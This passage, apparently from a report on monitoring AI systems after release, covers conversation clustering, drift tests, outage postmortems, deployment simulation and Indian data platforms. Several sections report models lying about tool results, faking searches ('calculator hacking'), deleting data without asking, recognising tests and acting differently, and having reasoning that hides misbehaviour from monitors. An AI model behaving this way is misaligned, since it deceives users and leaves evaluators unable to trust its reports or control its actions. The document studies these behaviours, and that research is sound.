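The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the team found no private information in the final groups.

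Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, and the pattern appeared only across accounts. Anthropic compared Clio's groups of conversations with the output of its safety classifiers to find topics that the classifiers flagged too often or too rarely.

Clustering can miss rare behavior, because discarding small groups to protect privacy also hides unusual cases. If the minimum group size is 50 conversations, a behavior must occur in at least 0.02% of a sample of 250,000 to form its own group. Clustering is therefore useful for finding common patterns that nobody expected, but finding a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations still requires a targeted search.

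Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Each team chose its own questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

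Such figures depend on how the researchers worded their questions. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can check the original text. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, which is public, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which has less casual and creative use. The results also don't describe all use of Claude, because the samples left out business customers and the Claude Code conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

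*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of Clio and invented patient conversations to show that an outsider could extract medical details about a targeted person despite Clio's privacy protections. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Imperial College London's privacy audit of the 2026 pilot identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out their kind of attack.

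*Urania* (2025) proposes stronger protection based on differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results. This usually requires adding random noise, which makes the results less detailed. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's rich descriptions. A department with a few thousand conversations on each benefit could lose substantial detail.

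### Detecting drift with a fixed set of prompts

Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's inputs or behavior. To detect a change in behavior, an evaluator can send the system the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the responses. The evaluator needs more than one response per prompt each time, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend running each prompt many times, each in a new session, and grouping responses with the same meaning. The evaluator can then compare the share of responses in each group with an earlier distribution. The researchers demonstrate the method by varying the prompts for two tasks, classifying borrowers and recommending music albums, but the same comparison works over time.

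Suppose that the department asks the widow's question 100 times at launch and 100 times three months later:

| Answer | At launch | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, she qualifies | 90% | 78% |
| Asks for more information | 8% | 10% |
| No, she does not qualify | 2% | 12% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (12% + 2% + 10%) = 12%

The difference ranges from 0% for identical distributions to 100% for distributions with no answers in common. Two samples of 100 from an unchanged assistant would differ by about 4% on average, and rarely by as much as 12%.

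Another measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions, p and q, with their average, m:

JS = ½ × Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.03 here. That value means little by itself, so an evaluator should compare it with the values obtained by repeatedly sampling an unchanged system.

Neither distance shows whether the change is good or bad. If the two columns were swapped, both distances would be the same, but the assistant would have improved. The department should also track the share of harmful answers, which rose here from 2% to 12%.

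Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that the method has practical limits. Repeated runs cost money, rare answers may not appear in the sample, and mistakes in grouping the answers can look like drift. A fixed set of prompts also doesn't test how the model handles new kinds of request. The department should keep the old prompts for comparison and add new ones as a separate series.

### Separating changes in users, model and software

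A model's score in production may fall only because the mix of conversations has changed. Suppose that an assistant consistently answers 90% of English conversations correctly, 64% of those in Devanagari and 49% of those in Hindi written in Latin letters. If the last group grows from 20% to 35% of traffic, while Devanagari falls from 55% to 45% and English from 25% to 20%, overall accuracy drops from 67.5% to 64%. Recalculating with the original shares gives 67.5% again, so the assistant has not become less accurate.

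To help separate the other causes, the department sends one set of fixed prompts through the complete assistant and another directly to the underlying model.

| What changed | Mix of real requests | Fixed prompts to the assistant | Fixed prompts to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Different | Same results | Same results |
| Software around the model | Same | Different results | Same results |
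| Model or the servers running it | Same | Different results | Different results |

The separation is imperfect, because people also change how they write when an assistant gets worse. The failure rate can also change when the grader's developer updates the grader, even if the assistant stays the same. Rerunning the grader on a fixed set of old conversations with known verdicts would reveal this.

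Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divide a system into five layers where a fault can start. For the helpline, these would be the preparation of messages and benefit rules, the model, any tools and multi-step plans it uses, the servers, and the service in which people act on the replies. None of the 94 sources they reviewed covers monitoring of all five layers, which makes it hard to trace a bad reply back to the fault that caused it.

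### Degraded responses that evaluations missed

In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the reports to three faults in the software that runs the models:

- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.
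- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting, which Anthropic introduced on August 25, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- **Token selection.** New code in late August exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular type of chip. The system sometimes dropped the most probable next token. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

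Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. The company gives several reasons, including noisy tests and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to have no common cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

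An average score was unlikely to reveal the routing fault early on, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Even if every misrouted request had failed, accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, well within the 3.5-point margin of error of a 500-item test with a score of 80%. But the fault affected some users more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. A monitor that counted affected users, or flagged people with several bad responses in a row, would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

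Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

Users again noticed problems before the company could reproduce them in early 2026. This time the causes lay in the software around the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

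| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waiting times | March 4 | April 7 |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug repeated on every later turn | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to write shorter responses | April 16 | April 20 |

Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Running the same fixed prompts in Claude Code and through the API could therefore have helped trace the problem to the software around the models. But short, single questions would have missed the second fault, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a drift test should include long and interrupted conversations.

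Before the first change, internal tests had shown slightly lower performance at medium effort, which the company accepted in return for faster responses. Users preferred better responses to faster ones. The tests had measured the drop in performance but not how much it mattered to users. Weeks of testing had found no decline from the third change, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test.

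Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reports. Such complaints do not measure how many people a fault affects, but they can show where to look. For example, users of OpenAI's coding agent complained that tasks took too long, although OpenAI's overall measurements showed response times improving. Sessions that users submitted revealed that the model was retrying some tasks with longer time limits, according to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

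### NIST's review of monitoring practice

NIST released its report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. The team began with 23 papers and expanded the review to 87. It also held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments by theme. Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples for the helpline:

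| Category | What it checks | Helpline example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of correct replies |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Response times and lost messages |
| Human factors | Whether people find it clear and useful | Whether people understand what to do next |
| Security | Whether it resists attacks and misuse | Attempts to obtain other people's records |
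| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Deletion of records on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it has wide effects on people's lives | Whether more eligible people claim benefits |

The main gap across all six is a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. Organizations also share little information about failures, partly because they have few incentives to. Within functionality, practitioners struggle to detect drift and often lack reliable correct answers to real requests. They also know little about who uses a system and what those users intend. Asking users directly is only a partial solution, because most ignore pop-up surveys and those who reply may be mainly the dissatisfied.

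Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security was more prominent in the literature. This suggests that researchers have neglected some problems that practitioners face. But the report collects experts' views, so the number of comments on a topic does not measure how serious it is.

Naveed and colleagues found a similar shortage of tested methods. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. A department that buys a monitoring product should therefore test it on known failures before relying on its alerts.

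### Why incident databases cannot give rates

Several organizations collect reports of harm from AI, including the OECD and the Partnership on AI. The number of reports depends on more than how often a system fails:

reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose one assistant has 20 incident reports after 100 million conversations and another has five after 10 million. The first has four times as many reports, but the second has two and a half times as many per conversation. Comparing these rates is fair only if people reported the same share of failures for both assistants. Incident databases usually don't include that share or the number of conversations.

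Incident databases also use different definitions of an incident, and workshop participants told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more use, more failures or more interest from journalists.

The helpline's complaints have the same weakness. A widow who is wrongly told that she does not qualify for a pension may believe it and never complain, so the failure that worries the department most could be almost absent from its complaint records. A database or complaint file can still show that a failure is possible, which is reason enough to write a test item for it or search the logs for it.

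### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must follow a written plan to systematically collect and analyze data on each system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Organizations that use high-risk systems must also monitor them and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

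High-risk uses include assessing whether people are entitled to public benefits. The Act would not cover a helpline that serves only people in India, but an EU agency with a similar assistant would have to check whether the assistant's use is high-risk.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

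Article 72 does not set a sample size or a maximum error rate for monitoring, so a provider has to choose both to suit the system's risks. For example, reading 200 conversations a week would be too few to reliably detect a serious failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

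## Predicting behaviour after release from earlier conversations

Monitoring measures how often a model misbehaves only after people have received the bad responses. A developer can estimate this rate before release by having the new model answer messages from old conversations. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on models in the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

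### The five steps

1. Sample conversation beginnings. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Generate the next response with the candidate model, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Audit the responses. An automated system looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the estimates. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and record the share of responses that the grader flags. This share is the forecast.
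5. Compare the forecast with reality. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Suppose the helpline's contractor proposes a new version of the assistant. In one old conversation, the widow asked about a pension, the old version asked for her income, and she replied "9,000". The new version writes the next message, and a grader checks whether it wrongly turns her away. Repeating this with 20,000 randomly chosen conversation beginnings would estimate how often the new version wrongly turns people away.

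The replay stops after one response, so it can't show how people would react to the new version, such as whether they would misunderstand a confusing question it asks. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### Design of the study

The team analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after a program had removed identifying details. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A grader based on GPT-5 checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results.

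The researchers compared the forecasts with those of two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI built from real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers used results from three earlier models to convert them into expected rates in ordinary use.

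The team made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, while its forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. It registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on April 20 and first looked at the real rates on April 21.

### Predicting the direction of change

For disallowed content, the team compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts in nine categories across three changes of model. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4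 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from that study.

Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. None of the four models produced a disallowed response to those prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. The simulation was right in nine of the other ten cases, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Much of the simulation's advantage therefore came from a category in which the older test was saturated.

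### Predicting the rates

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others. The rates here are per 100,000 responses:

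| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. This behavior became three times as common, but the forecast rate was 21 times too low and implied that the behavior would almost disappear.

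For the overall comparison, the team had chosen a scoring rule in advance:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged responses among N. Lower is better. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that it was the better forecaster overall.

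The simulation is behind because of fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and the published figures would put it ahead if those two categories were excluded. Without its success in predicting lies about tools, it would be much further behind. The rule gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories decide the outcome.

The simulation had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is of limited help to a developer, who learns which categories changed only after release. An assumption of no change is also bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed.

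The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and had a better average score (p = 0.047). This evidence is weak. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse, and it does not treat the final result as confirmatory. The p-value was 0.13 with the original March forecasts.

### Separating two sources of error

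A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real service, or because people send different messages after the release. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations once they were available.

| Comparison | Source of any difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and its real rates | Replay environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | Changed traffic |
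| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and its real rates | Both |

The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the replay environment halves a rate and the older traffic raises it by 60%, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of the real rate, which looks more accurate than a forecast with only one of the errors.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the real service, which they have since corrected.

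Changes in traffic mattered less but were not negligible. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the models' standing instructions could explain some of the weekly variation. The team had sampled conversations from long periods and now thinks the most recent ones would have worked better.

A developer can reduce the effect of a faulty environment by replaying the old model too. Suppose that the helpline's old version wrongly mentions a fee in 0.10% of real conversations, but in 0.20% of replayed ones. If the new version does so in 0.30% of replays, a better forecast is

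0.10% × (0.30% / 0.20%) = 0.15%

The correction assumes that the environment distorts both versions equally. For harassment, applying it to the published rates would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For sexual content, it would have lowered the forecast from 92 to about 81, further from the real rate of 110.

In its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compares that model's replays of earlier conversations with GPT-5.5's. It predicted a rise of about 40% in disallowed sexual content and a similar fall in bad responses about mental health. These were the only disallowed-content changes to pass its significance test, but the test gave each unchanged category a 10% chance of appearing to change.

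When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure only the error from the simulated environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation since making them.

### Finding new kinds of misbehavior

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behavior, so they could have learned of it by running the audit at the time. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Finding one fairly common behavior is little evidence of how many others such an audit would catch.

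For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new behaviors. The team had planned to rule out new behaviors that occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. Ruling them out requires an audit that detects every behavior appearing at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

### Recognition of tests by models

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it believes are real, but never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognizes every test and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is zero and its rate in real conversations is 1.9%. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

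Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to classify each one as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. The standard tests included SWE-bench, AIME and several alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives or cheats. They were often easy to recognise from obvious features such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real traffic.

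These figures show only what a model can recognize when asked, so the team also searched the reasoning the models produced while working. Explicit statements that this was a test of alignment appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test samples and 0.018% of real traffic. "Metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task, appeared in 62% to 76% of those samples and 0.12% of real traffic.

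Such reasoning doesn't always improve behavior. In OpenAI's earlier study of a version of its o3 model, metagaming increased during training, but misbehavior stayed high in many of the tests. A model can also misjudge what a test rewards. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that a model always looks safer when it recognizes a test.

Models' awareness of being tested has become a bigger problem since Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first noticed it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls a model that mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either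 way, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time for testing.

According to the same document, when OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself. GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in 2.8% of the same replays. Metagaming, however, was about equally common in real and simulated traffic. Replays may still be much harder for models to recognize than ordinary tests, but the close match found with GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models or for coding.

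Unexpected events may prompt models to mention tests. According to a reply on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' work, models do this in both real and simulated use when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it.

### Replaying conversations that use tools

Tools make replay harder because their results depend on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. The original files may no longer exist, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

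Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a judge model that was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

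That result depends on the judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated continuations won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The models and conversations also differed from those in the earlier result, but a stronger judge may have detected differences that the first judge missed.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI then monitored its own staff's use of the model and found increases of similar size. In the later replay of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for actions at least this serious and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

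Astra may have improved slightly less than this, because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning and may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. Checking the forecast against results after release would not reveal this problem, since a grader that misses the same failures before and after release can make an inaccurate forecast look accurate.

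The bank Nubank also screens customer service agents in simulated conversations before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and have caught failed tool calls. The simulation substitutes artificial responses for any tool that stores or changes data, so it does not test for delays, lasting changes or faults in the bank's own systems. For the helpline, a similar simulation could show that the assistant tried to change the wrong person's address, but not whether the department's database would have accepted the change.

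### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators had offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

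Estimates based on WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT traffic. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of 2.44 would give an estimate of about 24 or 4 in 100,000. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be correct in half.

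An outside body could use such estimates to learn whether a behavior's rate is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but not to verify a developer's claim that a rate had fallen by a third. Individual estimates can be much less accurate than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the estimates were off by a factor of about 11 or less.

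Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader had to judge misalignment without it, the average error in the main study rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error rose more for some behaviors. Sheahan and Carroll report that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer doesn't reveal the doubts behind it.

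Predictions from WildChat are least accurate for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the rest. A few extreme cases probably dominate that figure, because the average error over all misalignment categories was only 3.6. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so the model had few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

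Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic system that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

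This agreement does not show that ordinary chats can measure dangerous behavior. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts. An OpenAI judge might also favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but this does not rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

The age of the conversations is harder to fix, since LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about a million conversations, dates from 2023. Developers can also train on public conversations, as Ettinger and colleagues did with WildChat, so an evaluator who collects new ones should keep some private.

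### Conversations missing from the records

OpenAI's logs were also incomplete, so the forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The ChatGPT study covered only people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI staff, and developers who use the models through the API.

Checking the forecasts after release does not reveal this gap if the same filter applies to the new conversations. Suppose that 10% of the people who contact the helpline refuse to let staff read their messages, often because their problems are sensitive. The assistant gives a harmful answer in 4% of their conversations and 1% of the others. The real rate is

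0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

but both the replay and the later check would give 1%. Neither more recorded conversations nor weighting would help. The department could write test items about sensitive problems with the help of people who have experienced them. It could also check whether people who refuse ask for an officer more often, which it can count without reading their messages.

Old records also contain no examples of new uses. If the new version can read photographs of documents, people will send photographs, and replaying old text messages cannot predict the mistakes it will make in reading those photographs. The department would need invented examples or a small trial to find those mistakes.

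Rare and severe failures are the hardest to forecast. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the uneven sample. This does not work if no old conversation gives the new model an opportunity to misuse a new ability. For such failures, developers still need red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

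## Shared and national dataset platforms

Many organizations cannot afford to collect their own test data, particularly for languages or occupations that commercial benchmarks do not cover. Shared platforms spread the cost by letting many users share the same data, software or computers. Several governments now run such platforms as part of their national AI programs.

### Data catalogs and test services

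A data catalog helps people find and download data, but the evaluator still has to choose the items, check the answer keys and grade the responses. A test service runs a system on data that the service controls and returns the results.

If the helpline's contractor needs examples of Hindi in Latin letters, a catalog search might turn up a collection of old text messages. Its metadata (a structured description of the data) would show who collected the messages and when. The license determines what the department may do with them. A "no derivatives" license, for example, would not let the department publish questions adapted from the messages. Access controls let the owner decide who can download the collection, and version numbers let another evaluator obtain exactly the same files a year later.

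BODH, which the Indian government launched at an AI summit in February 2026, is a platform for testing health AI before large-scale use, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Developers send their algorithms to BODH without getting direct access to patients' records, India Med Today (2026) reports. They can use the platform for training as well as evaluation, so the host must keep the records for the two purposes separate. Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) still described BODH as under development in May.

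### AIKosh

AIKosh is mainly a catalog. IndiaAI, part of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, launched it in March 2025 with 316 datasets. Most of these were for creating or validating translation tools for Indian languages, according to WebJosh's *Government launches data platform for Indian AI models* (2025). The February 2026 figures below come from Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), and the December and August figures come from Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*, an article for the think tank IMPRI.

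| Date | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (launch) | 316 | Over 80 |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 |
| August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 |

By August, users had downloaded the platform's datasets and models 55,706 times, an average of about four times each. The government has allocated the platform 1.996 billion rupees (₹199.55 crore) over five years, or 1.9% of the budget of its national AI program, the IndiaAI Mission. The program's "Safe & Trusted AI" component has about a tenth as much as the platform.

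Organizations that contribute data choose one of three permissions:

| Permission | Who can find the dataset | Who can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Any registered user |
| Restricted | Anyone | Users whose requests the contributor approves |
| Private | The contributor | The contributor |

Restricted access gives a test's builder some control, because users must explain why they want the data. The builder can revoke access, but this does not delete copies people have already downloaded. Private access protects the items better, but the builder then has to run every evaluation.

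IndiaAI's *User manual for AIKosh* describes several features that help evaluators. Contributors select a license from a list, changes to a dataset's files create a new version, and users can return to earlier versions. For tables, the platform shows the number of missing values and simple statistics for each column. However, contributors can import datasets from public sites such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and GitHub, so a dataset that is new to AIKosh may already be in many models' training data.

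Each dataset also has an "AI readiness score", meant to help users judge how usable it is for AI. The manual doesn't give a formula for the score. *Data Readiness for AI*, a survey by Hiniduma, Byna and Bez hosted on AIKosh, defines readiness in terms of the quality, accessibility and suitability of data. But a file of 600 questions with no missing values and a clear license could still list wrong answers for 60 of them.

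Publication on AIKosh also does not show that anyone has checked the answer keys. The manual requires approval from both the contributor's organization and the AIKosh team, but under IndiaAI's *Terms of Use*, the platform does not actively pre-screen content or guarantee its accuracy.

There appears to be no published count of the evaluation datasets on AIKosh. The search filters described in the manual cover sector, format, license and similar properties, but not whether a dataset is for training or testing. The standard metadata fields do not record this either, although contributors can mention it in a description or tag. The terms of use allow people to upload evaluation scripts, so the platform can host complete benchmarks.

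The government mostly presents AIKosh as a resource for building AI. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), a minister told parliament that the platform's purpose was to give access to data for building AI applications. Counting all 13,970 datasets as test data would be a mistake. A researcher could estimate the share that are test sets by reading 200 randomly chosen dataset pages. If ten described a test set, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about three points.

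### Voice of India

AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the company Josh Talks launched the evaluation platform Voice of India in August 2026. Its scope includes language models, documents in Indian scripts, safety and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The results described here are for speech recognition.

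The speech benchmark in *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) contains 536 hours of unscripted conversation in 15 languages from 36,691 people. The team recruited speakers through Josh Talks' online community, paid them and gave each pair a topic to discuss. The researchers grouped India's districts into 139 clusters and took speech from each in proportion to its population. The full test set is private, but developers can request an evaluation on it and download an open subset.

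The sample follows the population but does not fully represent everyday speech. Within each group, the team favored passages with rare words, which probably makes the test harder, and discarded the worst recordings, which makes it easier. The number of speakers also varies widely between languages. Telugu has 7,833 speakers, with about five passages each, while Kannada has 320, with about 39 each. If the correlation between one person's passages were 0.05, the variance of the Kannada score would be 2.9 times what it would be for independent passages, compared with 1.2 times for Telugu.

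The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Word error rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words. It also counts valid alternative spellings as errors. In an example from Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026), a 13-word sentence contains "organise", "travelling" and three other words with alternative spellings. A system that uses the other spelling of all five words would have an error rate of 38%. Voice of India accepts any listed spelling, so the error rate is zero. This matters a great deal in India, where people often mix English words into other languages and write them in either language's script.

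Bhogale and colleagues tested 14 systems. These are the error rates of four of them in four languages:

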